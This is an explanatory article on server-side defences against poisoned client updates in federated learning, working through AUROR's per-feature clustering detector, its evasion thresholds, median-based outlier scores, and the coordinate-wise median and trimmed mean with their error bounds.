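# Detecting poisoned updates in federated learning by checking each feature at the server

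## What does the server see, and what is a feature?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays on many phones or inside many organisations. Each participant (a client) trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the result to a central server, which combines the results into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and were thinking of phones, because typed messages and private photos make good training data but few people want to upload them.

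The server never sees the training data, so it can't check whether a client trained honestly. A malicious client can return numbers that damage the shared model, an attack called poisoning. But the server has the numbers that every client sent in the same round. One family of defences compares clients on a single number at a time and looks for outliers.

### One round of training

A model is, for present purposes, a list of $d$ numbers, its parameters. The usual way to train it across clients is federated averaging, which Wei, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning*, still count among the two most representative schemes. A round goes like this:

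1. The server picks $n$ clients at random and sends each of them the current parameters.
2. Each client runs gradient descent on its own data. It computes the gradient (for each parameter, how fast the model's error would grow if that parameter grew) and moves every parameter a small step the other way, usually many times over.
3. Each client returns its update, a list of $d$ numbers.
4. The server averages the updates, and a client with more training examples gets more weight: $w_{\text{new}} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{N_k}{N} w_k$, where $w_k$ holds client $k$'s parameters after training, $N_k$ is its number of examples and $N$ is the total.

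Clients send gradients in some systems, and the new parameters or the change in the parameters in others. All clients in a round start from the same model, so the server can subtract the starting parameters from the new ones to get the changes. The lists are long. Two networks for reading handwritten digits in the 2016 paper had 199,210 and 1,663,370 parameters, and both are much smaller than current models.

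Plain averaging lets a single client shift the average by any amount, because it doesn't limit the values a client can send. Suppose ten clients have equal amounts of data, and consider one entry of the update. Nine honest clients send 0.08, 0.09, 0.09, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.11, 0.11 and 0.12. If the tenth also sends 0.10, the average is 0.10. If it sends −1.9, the average is −0.10, and that parameter of the shared model moves in the wrong direction. In general, a client must change its own value by $n\delta$ to move an equally weighted average of $n$ values by $\delta$.

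The standard deviation of the nine honest values (the honest spread) is about 0.012, so −1.9 lies more than 150 honest spreads from their mean and is easy to detect. Real attacks are usually subtler, and several malicious clients can split the shift among themselves, which makes each of them harder to detect.

### Poisoned data, poisoned updates

A malicious client can corrupt its training data, for instance by swapping labels, and then train as usual (data poisoning), or it can write the numbers in the update directly (model poisoning). *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction, describing data poisoning as harming the model indirectly and model poisoning as altering parameters or gradients. An update from poisoned data is still the output of gradient descent on some dataset, but a directly written update need not correspond to any ordinary training,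 as *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) points out, and this makes the attack stronger.

From the server's side, data poisoning is a special case of model poisoning. Whatever a client did to its data, the server receives $d$ numbers that the client could have entered by hand. Wei and colleagues report this view, as does REMINDER's *Detailed report on vulnerabilities of existing approaches to an array of attacks* (2024), from a European research project.

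It is less clear how dangerous mislabelled data is on its own. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) cites work in which it was largely ineffective because averaging diluted it. *AUROR* (Shen, Tople and Saxena, 2016), which introduced an early detector that checks one feature at a time, reports a much stronger effect. Its experiment split a set of handwritten digits among 30 clients, and the malicious clients trained only on mislabelled copies of one digit. Averaged over pairs of digits, the shared model misread that digit as the attacker intended 65% of the time when 10% of clients were malicious, and 96% of the time when 30% were. The two findings may well be compatible, because clients that poison their entire dataset and make up a tenth or more of the total are hard to dilute.

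Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. A targeted attack makes the model give wrong answers on inputs the attacker chooses and leaves its other answers mostly unchanged. In a backdoor attack, those inputs carry a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. The US standards agency NIST (2025) observes that damage from untargeted attacks usually shows up in routine performance metrics. An operator might therefore notice it without inspecting any updates.

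Targeted damage can be harder to notice, depending on the task. In a second experiment, on German traffic signs, Shen and colleagues had 30% of clients label bicycle crossings as wild-animal crossings. The model made that mistake on 79% of bicycle signs, while its overall accuracy fell by 9 percentage points from 84%. On the digits, accuracy fell by an average of 24 points from 86%. There are 43 kinds of traffic sign and ten digits, so misclassifying one digit affects a much larger share of the task.

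### What the server has to assume

Work on detection usually assumes that the server follows the procedure honestly, and McMahan and colleagues concede that clients still have to trust it to some degree. It also assumes that malicious clients are a minority and that the server sees each client's update separately, which rules out secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates.

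The most important assumption is that malicious clients are a minority. A server with no trusted data can only compare clients with one another, so if most are malicious, the honest ones look like outliers. Shen and colleagues require fewer than $n/2$ malicious clients, although they let those clients collude and know the learning algorithm. *FedNIA* (2025), a more recent defence, also assumes an honest majority. According to Wei and colleagues, attack studies typically set the malicious share at 5%, 10% or 20%. Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues, in *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, say existing defences break down when the malicious share reaches somewhere between 25% and 50%, and propose a filter meant to work even when malicious clients far outnumber honest ones.

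Malicious clients that are a minority of the population can still make up half or more of a round. If 20% of a very large population is malicious and the server draws ten clients at random, five or more of the ten will be malicious in about 3% of rounds. The majority argument would then fail in about thirty of every thousand rounds. Whether 20% is realistic depends on how much money or effort an attacker needs for each client. *Responsible Development of Smart Information Systems* (Marchal, Roshan and Kirichenko, 2020) notes that in its own setting, controlling many clients is expensive because each one needs a paid software licence or a break-in. But if anyone can register for free, one attacker can pose as hundreds of clients.

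Another, less explicit assumption is that honest clients resemble one another. This assumption is less reliable when client data is heterogeneous, meaning that the clients' datasets differ in distribution.

### Three meanings of "feature"

In most of machine learning, a feature is a column of the training data, such as age, packet length, or the brightness of one pixel. Papers on poisoning also use the word for a coordinate of the update, which is the number for one model parameter, and for statistics that the server computes from the update, such as its overall size.

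Some papers use "feature" in more than one sense. Shen and colleagues call the 784 pixels of a digit image features, and also use the word for the gradient values that clients submit. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) describes 8 "features" as a thousandth of a digit model, where the word must mean parameters, but also calls the black regions of the images irrelevant features.

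From here on, a feature is any single number that the server takes or computes from an update and compares across clients. An "input feature" is a column of training data. The server never sees input features, so what it can infer about them depends on how they map onto the update's coordinates.

The mapping is cleanest in logistic regression, a simple model for yes-or-no questions. It computes $z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + b$ from the input features and turns $z$ into a predicted probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. With the true label $y$ equal to 0 or 1, the usual error measure is $-y\log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$. Its derivative with respect to $z$ works out to $p - y$, and $z$ grows by $x_j$ for each unit of $w_j$. Multiply the two, average over the client's $m$ examples, and the gradient for weight $j$ is

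$$g_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(p_i - y_i)\,x_{ij}.$$

Each weight's coordinate is the product of one input feature and prediction minus label, averaged over the client's examples. Apart from the constant $b$, coordinates and input features match one to one. If an input feature is zero in all of a client's examples, its coordinate is zero. McMahan and colleagues note that this is a privacy problem when the input features are word counts, because the non-zero coordinates reveal which words someone typed.

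For example, a model flags malicious network connections from their packet length and duration, both in scaled units. Its weights are all still zero, so every prediction is 0.5. One client holds a malicious connection (label 1) with packet length 2 and duration 1, and a harmless connection (label 0) with packet length 0 and duration 1. Prediction minus label is −0.5 for the malicious connection and +0.5 for the harmless one. The packet-length coordinate is therefore $(-0.5\cdot 2 + 0.5\cdot 0)/2 = -0.5$, and the duration coordinate is $(-0.5\cdot 1 + 0.5\cdot 1)/2 = 0$.

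Suppose the client falsifies the malicious connection's packet length, changing it from 2 to 6. The packet-length coordinate becomes −1.5 and the duration coordinate stays at 0. If the client flips that connection's label instead, both coordinates become 0.5, because a false label changes the coordinate of every input feature that isn't zero in the example.

However, falsifying one input feature leaves the other coordinates unchanged only while that feature's weight is zero, and training soon changes that weight. Suppose the packet-length weight has reached 0.5 and the other weights are still zero. The same falsification now also moves the prediction for that connection from 0.73 to 0.95, and the prediction affects every coordinate. Packet length goes from −0.27 to −0.14, and duration changes almost as much, from 0.12 to 0.23. A client that edits its update directly can change one coordinate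 without changing the others, whatever the weights are.

In a neural network, changing one input feature affects many more coordinates. The smaller digit network of McMahan and colleagues connects 784 pixels to 200 units, those to 200 more, and those to ten outputs. Each pixel has 200 weights of its own, and each weight's gradient is the pixel's brightness times an error passed back to the unit. Brightening one pixel also changes the units' outputs, which multiply the errors in the gradients of the 40,000 weights in the next layer and the 2,000 in the last. It changes the errors too, and so the gradients of the other pixels' weights. A black pixel contributes nothing and a unit that is switched off passes nothing on, but one pixel can still affect a large part of the 199,210 coordinates. The server therefore usually can't trace a strange coordinate back to a tampered input feature.

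Summary statistics compress many coordinates into a few numbers. *FLTracer* (2023) derives four features from each update. In tests on a standard image dataset with heterogeneous clients, these features separated malicious from honest clients better than the raw update did. Marchal and colleagues, at the security company F-Secure, wanted to protect a simpler model that consists of counts of how often one program starts another on customers' computers. They sorted the program pairs into bands by rarity and kept nine. For each of the nine, they computed the band's share of all the client's program launches and the share of its most frequent pair, which makes 18 features in all.

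They then inflated one count in each of 500 client models. Of the six most-frequent-pair shares they plotted, only one changed visibly, from roughly 0.00001 to between 0.01 and 0.1. The total share of the same band must have risen too, since a sum of counts is at least as large as its largest term. Attacking one coordinate therefore shifted at least two features. Whether an attack counts as one-feature (shifting a single feature) or all-feature (shifting every one) depends on which features the server computes.

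### Measuring a detector

Suppose 100 clients take part, 20 of them malicious, and the server flags 22.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious clients | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Honest clients | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

The detection rate is the share of malicious clients that the server flags, here 18/20 or 90%. The false alarm rate is the share of honest clients that it flags, 4/80 or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged clients that are malicious, 18/22 or 82%.

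None of these shows how much harm the attack does. If the server drops the flagged clients, it averages the remaining 78 updates, two of which are still malicious. Finding out whether those two matter requires testing the finished model. The attack success rate is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. If the model classifies 10 of 200 bicycle signs as wild animals, the rate is 5%. A clean model also makes some of these mistakes, so the rate should be compared with a clean model's.

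Precision also needs care because it depends on how common malicious clients are. In a 2020 test by Marchal and colleagues, one setting of their detector caught all 4,500 poisoned models and wrongly flagged 3 of 500 clean ones. Its false alarm rate was 0.6% and its precision was 99.9%, but nine-tenths of the test set was poisoned. Their single-attacker experiments had one poisoned model among 3,149. At the same rates, the server would flag that model and about 19 honest ones, for a precision of 5%.

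## How does a detector that examines one feature at a time work?

Shen and colleagues built AUROR, their 2016 detector, for a training system by Shokri and Shmatikov in which clients add random noise to their gradients for privacy before uploading them. Each feature is one of these noisy gradients, so it is one coordinate of the update.

The design rests on two expectations. When clients hold similar data, honest clients send similar values for every feature. And poisoning changes some features far more than others. The server doesn't know what the attacker wants, so it has to find out which features those are before it can use them. The steps are:

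1. For every feature, the server sorts the clients into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering method. It places two centres on the number line, assigns each client to the nearer one, moves each centre to the mean of its group, and repeats the last two operations until no client changes group.
2. If the two centres end up more than a threshold α apart, the feature is indicative. The server ignores all the others from here on.
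3. On each indicative feature, the clients in the smaller group are suspicious, because AUROR assumes that most clients are honest.
4. The server excludes every client that is suspicious on more than a share τ of the indicative features. Shen and colleagues set τ to 50%.
5. The server trains the model again without the excluded clients.

In symbols, let $c_{j1}$ and $c_{j2}$ be the two centres for feature $j$, and let $J$ be the set of features with $|c_{j1}-c_{j2}|>\alpha$. Client $k$ gets the score

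$$s_k=\frac{\text{number of features in } J \text{ on which } k \text{ is in the smaller group}}{\text{number of features in } J},$$

and the server excludes the client if $s_k>\tau$.

The method needs α because k-means returns two groups even for thirty nearly identical numbers, and τ because an honest client will sometimes land in the wrong group. The score only counts the features on which a client falls in the smaller group, so a value just inside that group adds as much to the score as an extreme one.

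The server runs the k-means step on gradients from the first ten epochs (an epoch is one pass over the training data). Shen and colleagues say that malicious and honest clients already differ enough by then, and that stopping there saves computation. They don't explain how they combine the ten epochs. In their plot of one traffic-sign coordinate, the averages of both groups stay within roughly 0.001 of zero, so the groups are at most about 0.002 apart in any one epoch. That is less than the α of 0.0045 they use for that dataset. If the server treats the ten values as one list, the distance can reach about $0.002\sqrt{10}\approx 0.006$, which is above α, so they may do this. The example below uses a single epoch.

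### Six clients and four features

Clients A to F are training a digit model, and E and F have labelled their 7s as 8s. The server checks four features: a weight in an early layer, the biases (constant terms) of the output units for 7 and 8, and one weight leading into the unit for 8. The values are invented and given in thousandths, so α = 0.02 means the centres must be more than 20 apart.

| Client | Early weight | Bias of 7 | Bias of 8 | Weight into 8 |
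|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 0.4 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| C | −0.3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 0.3 | −1 | 2 | −21 |
| E (malicious) | −0.2 | 29 | −38 | −25 |
| F (malicious) | 0.3 | 31 | −42 | −1 |

For the bias of 7, the centres start at the lowest and highest values, −2 and 31. A, B, C and D are nearer to −2, and E and F are nearer to 31. The group means are −0.5 and 30, and none of the six changes group when the centres move to those means. The centres are then 30.5 apart, so the feature is indicative, and E and F are suspicious. The bias of 8 gives the same two groups, with centres at 1 and −40.

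On the early weight, k-means puts C and E in one group and the remaining four clients in another. The centres are only about 0.5 apart, so the server drops the feature and does not penalise C for sharing a group with E, which is malicious.

For the weight into 8, D and E form the smaller group, centred at −23, and the other four are centred at 2. The distance between the centres is 25, so this feature is indicative too. But the smaller group includes D, which is honest, and leaves out F, which isn't.

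Client E is suspicious on all three indicative features, F on two (67%) and D on one (33%). The server therefore excludes E and F and keeps D. The average gradient for the bias of 7 is 9.7 with all six clients and −0.5 without E and F.

### Results on digits and traffic signs

Shen and colleagues tested AUROR against the previous section's attacks on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). Each of the 30 clients held 2,000 digits or 1,300 signs, and three, six or nine were malicious. They set α to 0.02 for the digits and 0.0045 for the signs.

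The detection rate was 100% on both datasets at all three malicious shares. After the server excluded the malicious clients and retrained the model, the attack success rate was below 5% in every case, and only 1% or 2% for the attack that makes the model read bicycle signs as wild-animal signs. Accuracy on the digits was 0, 1 and 3 percentage points below a clean model's with three, six and nine malicious clients. Excluding nine clients left 42,000 of the 60,000 digits for retraining, which might explain the 3-point drop. Accuracy did not drop for the bicycle-sign attack.

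The paper reports no false alarm rate, but it mentions the honest clients that came under suspicion. When nine clients labelled 7s as 8s, two honest clients came under suspicion on 3 of the 64 indicative features. In one traffic-sign test, two honest clients came under suspicion on 2 of the 9 indicative features. In both tests, this was well under half of the features.

This result is strong, but on an easy case. A client whose entire dataset is one class with one false label is about as conspicuous as a poisoned client can be.

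### Why false labels show in the final layer

Few coordinates were indicative. With nine malicious clients, there were 64 for 7s labelled as 8s, 67 for 1s labelled as 4s, 36 for the bicycle signs and 55 for 20 km/h signs labelled as 80 km/h. All were in the network's final layer, which has one unit per class and computes a score for each class from the network's internal signals. In the traffic-sign network, this layer has 64 inputs and 43 units, so it has $64\cdot 43+43=2{,}795$ parameters. The 36 indicative coordinates for the bicycle signs are about 1.3% of these.

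Shen and colleagues plot two coordinates from the 7-to-8 attack. One is a weight in the first hidden layer, whose average gradient looks much the same for honest and malicious clients. The other is the bias of the eighth unit in the final layer, where the two groups clearly separate. This unit belongs to digit 7 if the count starts at one and to digit 8 if it starts at zero, and the attack involves both digits. They reason that the final layer has the most influence on the result, so poisoning changes it most.

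Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, derive the effect from the gradient itself. The network converts the scores $o_1,\dots,o_C$ of its $C$ output units into probabilities $p_i=e^{o_i}/\sum_j e^{o_j}$. The usual error measure is $-\sum_i y_i\log p_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest. Its derivative with respect to $o_i$ is

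$$\delta_i=p_i-y_i,$$

which is prediction minus label again, as in logistic regression, but now with one value for each class. The gradient of unit $i$'s bias is $\delta_i$, and the gradient of a weight into unit $i$ is $\delta_i$ times the signal that arrives through that weight.

Suppose the model is given an image of a 7 and assigns probability 0.8 to 7, 0.1 to 8 and 0.1 to the other digits combined. With the correct label, $\delta_7=-0.2$ and $\delta_8=0.1$. With the label 8, both signs reverse, giving $\delta_7=0.8$ and $\delta_8=-0.9$. The other eight units have a label of 0 in either case, so the false label directly affects only the parameters of the units for 7 and 8. As training goes on, errors on the other classes shrink, but Jebreel and colleagues expect the errors on these two to stay large because honest and malicious clients keep reversing each other's changes.

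The signal is less clear in earlier layers, because the error that reaches each unit mixes the errors of all the units after it, and because early layers mostly detect patterns that many classes share. Jebreel and colleagues measured this on a network with about 11 million parameters that classifies small photographs. One client trained honestly, then labelled its cats as dogs and trained again. The table gives the length of each gradient (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and the angle between the two.

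| Part of the gradient | Length, honest | Length, poisoned | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 351,123 | 351,107 | 0.41° |
| Final layer | 72.94 | 100.23 | 69° |
| Units for cat and dog | 23.38 | 64.43 | 115° |
| Other final-layer units | 55.30 | 65.95 | 18° |

A server that compared only whole updates would find almost no difference between the two gradients, even though they point in broadly opposite directions on the two units that matter. This comparison makes detection look somewhat easier than it would be in practice, because the same client produced both gradients and a real server must also handle differences between clients.

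More recent defences against false labels still examine the final layer, but no longer one number at a time. Jebreel and colleagues find the two output units with the largest gradients and group clients using all of those units' parameters together. Liu and Papadimitratos (2026), in *FedTrident*, do much the same for a model that recognises road conditions, but also consider how much clients differ in the direction of change. *GShield* (2025) describes a defence that clusters clients' last-layer gradients and then checks later updates against what it has learned about harmless ones.

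AUROR treats the smaller group as malicious. Liu and Papadimitratos instead choose the denser group, since clients with the same false labels send similar updates. They also subtract an excluded client's past contributions from the current model, which takes much less computation than retraining from scratch, as AUROR does.

The argument that poisoning shows in the final layer applies to false labels. A client that writes its update directly can change any layer. AUROR checks every coordinate, so it could in principle detect such changes, but Shen and colleagues tested it only on mislabelled data.

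### Can an attacker stay below the threshold?

Shen and colleagues claim that AUROR offers a "strong guarantee against evasion", meaning that an attacker can avoid detection only by weakening the attack until it no longer achieves its purpose. They tested two ways of weakening it: using fewer malicious clients, and having each one poison less of its data.

With one malicious client among 30, AUROR still had a 100% detection rate on the digits. On the bicycle signs, the detection rate fell to 60%, but the attack succeeded only 3% of the time and accuracy fell by 1 point. Filtered models made the same mistake on 1% or 2% of bicycle signs, so the attacker gained almost nothing.

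The tests with less poisoned data give it much weaker support. In this digit experiment, the malicious clients labelled 5s as 3s. Each cell gives the average detection rate, then the average attack success rate.

| Malicious clients | 14% of their data poisoned | 18% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 30 | 33%, 21% | 100%, 20% | 100%, 21% |
| 6 of 30 | 0%, 34% | 100%, 38% | 100%, 45% |
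| 9 of 30 | 74%, 54% | 100%, 69% | 100%, 68% |

The cells with 100% detection look odd because excluding every malicious client should have made the attack fail, as it did in the main experiment, where success stayed below 5%. Shen and colleagues most likely measured the success rates before the server excluded any clients, though they don't say so. If so, the success rate after exclusion with nine clients and 14% poisoned data would be below 54%, because the server would have caught about three quarters of the malicious clients. The 34% figure holds either way, because the server excludes no malicious clients when the detection rate is 0%.

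Six clients with 280 false labels each, together 2.8% of all the training images, went undetected and made the model read about a third of all 5s as 3s. Overall accuracy fell by 3 points, no more than the drop the filter itself caused with nine malicious clients, so an operator who watched only accuracy might well miss the attack. Whether the attacker has failed, as Shen and colleagues conclude, depends on the application. An error rate of one third on one sender's messages may be tolerable in a spam filter, but the same rate on one kind of road sign is not tolerable in a car.

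Hiding the attack does make it less successful. With fully poisoned datasets, six malicious clients reached an average success rate of 91% across all pairs of digits. The drop to 34% is a real loss for the attacker, though the 91% is not for this particular pair. But most of that loss comes before the attack escapes detection at all. Reducing the share of poisoned data from 18% to 14% lowers detection from 100% to zero, but lowers success only from 38% to 34%.

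Detection drops so suddenly because α is a hard cut-off. In the worked example, suppose E and F poison less data and all their values shrink to two fifths. The centres are then 12.5 apart on the bias of 7, 17 apart on the bias of 8, and just under 18 apart on the weight into 8. These distances are all below α, so no feature is indicative and nobody is marked as suspicious. The attack still moves the average gradient for the bias of 7 to 3.7, compared with −0.5 without E and F. Its effect has shrunk by a bit more than half, but the detection rate has fallen from 100% to 0%.

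On the traffic signs, it isn't clear that avoiding detection makes an attack less successful. With six malicious clients, the detection rate rose from 33% to 70% to 100% as the poisoned share of their data rose from 50% to 70% to 90%. The attack success rates were 31%, 13% and 22%, so the attack succeeded most often where it was detected least often. That pattern is probably noise, because individual success rates at 90% poisoned data ranged from 1.6% to 57.8%. But with that much noise, the averages also can't show that an attack must be weak to avoid detection.

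The tests also leave out a more ordinary attack, in which a client changes the labels on its own 5s and otherwise leaves its data as it was. Because the ten digits are about equally common, this would poison about a tenth of the client's data, which is less than the smallest share in the table. AUROR with α = 0.02 could well miss this attack even if the attacker made no effort to hide it. How much damage it would do is unknown.

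"Guarantee" is therefore too strong a word, because Shen and colleagues only measured how much damage some weakened attacks did. They didn't prove a limit for every attack or search for the most damaging attack that stays under α. The attack's timing also matters. *Shielding Collaborative Learning* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2019) describes AUROR as working when a malicious client submits poisoned models in every round. If a client was honest for the first ten epochs, the k-means step would have no poisoned updates from it to detect.

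### The choice of α, and the need for similar clients

Shen and colleagues say the right α depends on how the training data is distributed. Their value for the digits is more than four times their value for the signs, and they don't explain how they chose either. To choose α, a server that can't see the data would need either a sample of similar data or some experience with earlier attacks on the same model. Jebreel and colleagues list this need for prior knowledge among AUROR's weaknesses.

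α is also a fixed distance, which takes no account of how closely the honest clients agree. On the bias of 7 in the worked example, the honest spread is about 1.1. In the weakened attack, E and F send about 12, which is some 11 honest spreads from the honest mean, and AUROR still ignores the feature because the centres are less than 20 apart. A test that measured distances in honest spreads would have flagged both of them easily.

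The opposite error occurs when honest clients differ a lot. In both experiments the clients held equal shares of one dataset, so their data was alike. Later authors doubt that AUROR works when clients' data differs. Zhao and colleagues call it unsuitable for heterogeneous data, and a table in the survey *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning* (2020) lists it as working only when clients' data has the same distribution. The same table lists it as not working against targeted poisoning, which is hard to reconcile with the experiments above. Another survey, *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022), warns that k-means could fail to find the right groups. Jebreel and colleagues expect both missed attacks and false alarms.

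In the worked example, D is honest but has an unusual value, −21, on the weight into 8. Suppose there is no attack, and E and F send ordinary values, 1 and 2 on that weight. D is then alone in the smaller group, and the centres are 23.4 apart, so the feature is indicative. Because no other feature is indicative, D is suspicious on 100% of the indicative features and the server excludes it. The server kept D during the attack, when D sent exactly the same update, because the attack had made two other features indicative and D looked normal on both. Marchal and colleagues later saw AUROR flag many honest models when few or none were poisoned.

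Now suppose E and F attack only the bias of 7 and send ordinary values for the other three features. If D also sent only ordinary values, the bias of 7 would be the only indicative feature, and the server would exclude E and F with scores of 100%. But D's unusual value makes the weight into 8 indicative as well. D, E and F are then each suspicious on one of two indicative features, so each scores 50%. The server excludes only clients that score above 50%, so it excludes nobody. A client that attacks just one feature scores lower when honest clients split into separate groups on more features.

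## Which other tests can be applied to each feature?

A test that measured distances in units of the honest clients' spread would have caught the weakened attack that AUROR missed in the six-client example. But the server doesn't know which clients are honest, so it can't compute that spread directly, and any estimate from all the clients includes the malicious ones.

### Fixed ranges and median-based scores

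In the simplest alternative, the server sets a lower and an upper limit for a feature in advance and flags every client whose value falls outside them. This works even if most clients are malicious, because the test doesn't compare clients with each other. It also limits the damage an unflagged client can do. If ten clients are weighted equally, one that stays within the range can move the average by at most a tenth of the range's width.

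The limits are hard to choose. In the first section's example, nine honest clients send values between 0.08 and 0.12, and the tenth sends −1.9. Limits of −0.5 and 0.5 catch the tenth client, but they would let it send −0.4, which is more than 40 honest spreads from the honest mean. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *SoK* that honest updates vary less as the model converges, so limits that suit the first rounds become too loose later.

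The server can instead compute new limits in every round. The textbook method divides each client's distance from the mean by the standard deviation and flags any score above 3. It misses the outlier in these ten values, −1.9, because that value itself pulls the mean to −0.10 and raises the standard deviation to 0.60. The outlier's score is about 1.8/0.60, which is just under 3 when computed from unrounded values.

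A value of −1,900 would pass too, because no score in a round of $n$ clients can exceed $\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 3 for ten clients. If one value differs from the mean by $D$, the other $n-1$ deviations must add up to $-D$, so their squares add up to at least $D^2/(n-1)$. Adding $D^2$ and dividing by $n$ gives a variance of at least $D^2/(n-1)$, which limits the score to $\sqrt{n-1}$. If $k$ clients send the same extreme value, the maximum falls to $\sqrt{(n-k)/k}$. This is 2 for both two malicious clients in ten and twenty in a hundred, so larger rounds don't help if the malicious share stays the same.

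Median-based scores avoid this. Let $x_{kj}$ be client $k$'s value for feature $j$, and let $\mathrm{med}_j$ be the median of all the clients' values. The median absolute deviation, or MAD, is the median of the clients' distances from that median, and the score divides one by the other:

$$r_{kj}=\frac{|x_{kj}-\mathrm{med}_j|}{\mathrm{MAD}_j},\qquad \mathrm{MAD}_j=\mathrm{med}\{|x_{1j}-\mathrm{med}_j|,\dots,|x_{nj}-\mathrm{med}_j|\}.$$

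The median of the ten values is 0.10. Their sorted distances from it are 0, 0, 0, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 2.0, so the MAD is 0.01. No honest client scores above 2. The table shows the tenth client's scores on both tests for different values it could send.

| Tenth client sends | Standard deviations from the mean | MADs from the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 2.8 | 10 |
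| −1.9 | 3.0 | 200 |

For values that follow a bell curve, one standard deviation is about 1.48 MADs, so the usual cut-off of 3 standard deviations is about 4.4 MADs.

This score also catches the weakened attack on the bias of 7. In thousandths, E and F send 11.6 and 12.4, and the honest clients send between −2 and 1. The median is 0.5 and the MAD is 2, so E and F score 5.6 and 6.0, and no honest client scores above 1.3. If the score used the mean and standard deviation instead, E and F, which make up a third of the clients, would score only 1.3 and 1.5.

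But median-based scores still rely on an honest majority, and they don't help an unusual honest client. When nobody attacks, client D's −21 on the weight into 8 lies 23 MADs from the median. The score also fails when more than half the clients send the same number, because the MAD is then zero. This can easily happen when most clients have no data that activates a certain weight. They all send 0 for it, and any client that does have such data gets an infinite score.

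### The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean

The server can also keep every participant and replace the average with a statistic that extreme values barely affect. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analyse two such statistics, both computed one coordinate at a time, in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. "Byzantine" is the usual term for participants that may send anything.

The coordinate-wise median takes the ordinary median of the clients' values for each coordinate. The trimmed mean has a setting β, between 0 and one half. For each coordinate, the server removes the largest βn and the smallest βn of the n values and averages the rest:

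$$g_j=\frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,n}\sum_{x\in U_j}x,$$

where $U_j$ is the set of remaining values.

The median of the ten values is 0.10. For the trimmed mean with β = 0.1, the server removes the lowest value (−1.9) and the highest (0.12) and averages the other eight, which gives 0.0975. Both results are close to the honest mean of 0.10, whereas the plain average is −0.10. But β must be at least as large as the share of malicious clients. If a second client sends −1.9 instead of 0.10, the server still removes only one of the two bad values at β = 0.1, and the trimmed mean falls to −0.15. The median falls only to 0.095.

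Yin and colleagues tested both rules on handwritten digits. Their malicious clients replaced every label $y$ with $9-y$, so 0s became 9s, and then trained normally. The table gives the finished model's accuracy.

| | Logistic regression, 2 of 40 clients malicious | Neural network, 1 of 10 malicious |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, plain average | 88.0% | 94.3% |
| Attack, plain average | 76.8% | 77.3% |
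| Attack, median | 87.2% | 87.4% |
| Attack, trimmed mean | 86.9% | 90.7% |

The median and the trimmed mean both recover nearly all the lost accuracy for logistic regression, but the neural network is still 7 points less accurate with the median than without an attack. The median may lose more than the trimmed mean because it uses only the middle one or two values for each coordinate and ignores the rest, nearly all of which are honest.

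### The error rate, and when it applies

The paper's main contribution is a limit on how far an attacker can push the trained model. Suppose $n$ clients hold $m$ examples each and a share $q$ of the clients is malicious. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the number of parameters, the distance between the trained parameters and the best possible ones is at most about

$$\frac{q}{\sqrt m}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}+\frac1m$$

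for the median. For the trimmed mean the last term disappears, provided β is a fixed multiple of $q$. Setting β much higher than necessary makes the bound worse.

The first term is the error the attacker can add. A single client's gradient is off by about $1/\sqrt m$ because it has only $m$ examples, so a malicious client can hide a shift of about that size. The second term is ordinary sampling error, which is present even without an attack. The two terms are equal when $q=1/\sqrt n$, which is 10% of clients when there are 100. The third term arises because the median and the mean of a lopsided distribution differ, and it matters little if each client has at least as many examples as there are clients. Yin and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the first two terms by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

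These results assume that every client draws its examples independently from the same distribution, which rules out heterogeneous data. The model's error must also be a smooth function of its parameters and, for the rates above, strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. A neural network's error isn't strongly convex, so for neural networks Yin and colleagues prove only that training reaches a point where the gradient is small. The results for the median require gradients with limited variance and skewness, while those for the trimmed mean require the stronger condition that very large gradients are exponentially rare.

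The theorem for the median also requires more than about $4d$ clients for a model with $d$ parameters, and a logarithmic factor raises this further. The digit network has 199,210 parameters, so it would need at least 800,000 clients. The logistic regression in the paper's own test has more than 7,800 parameters but was trained with 40 clients, so the theorem can't explain why the median worked well there.

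The error bounds also grow with the number of parameters, $d$. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) restates them with the attacker's term as $q\sqrt d/\sqrt m$ for the median and $qd/\sqrt m$ for the trimmed mean. The bounds grow because an error of size $s$ on each of $d$ coordinates adds up to a distance of $s\sqrt d$, and for the digit network $\sqrt d$ is about 446. Under weaker assumptions about the gradients, *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) finds that rules working one coordinate at a time are worse than the best possible method by a factor of $\sqrt d$.

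### The malicious client stays

Unlike flagging, the median and trimmed mean can't exclude an honest client by mistake, and the median needs no cut-off or guess at the share of malicious clients. But neither method identifies the attackers, so the same clients can attack again in the next round.

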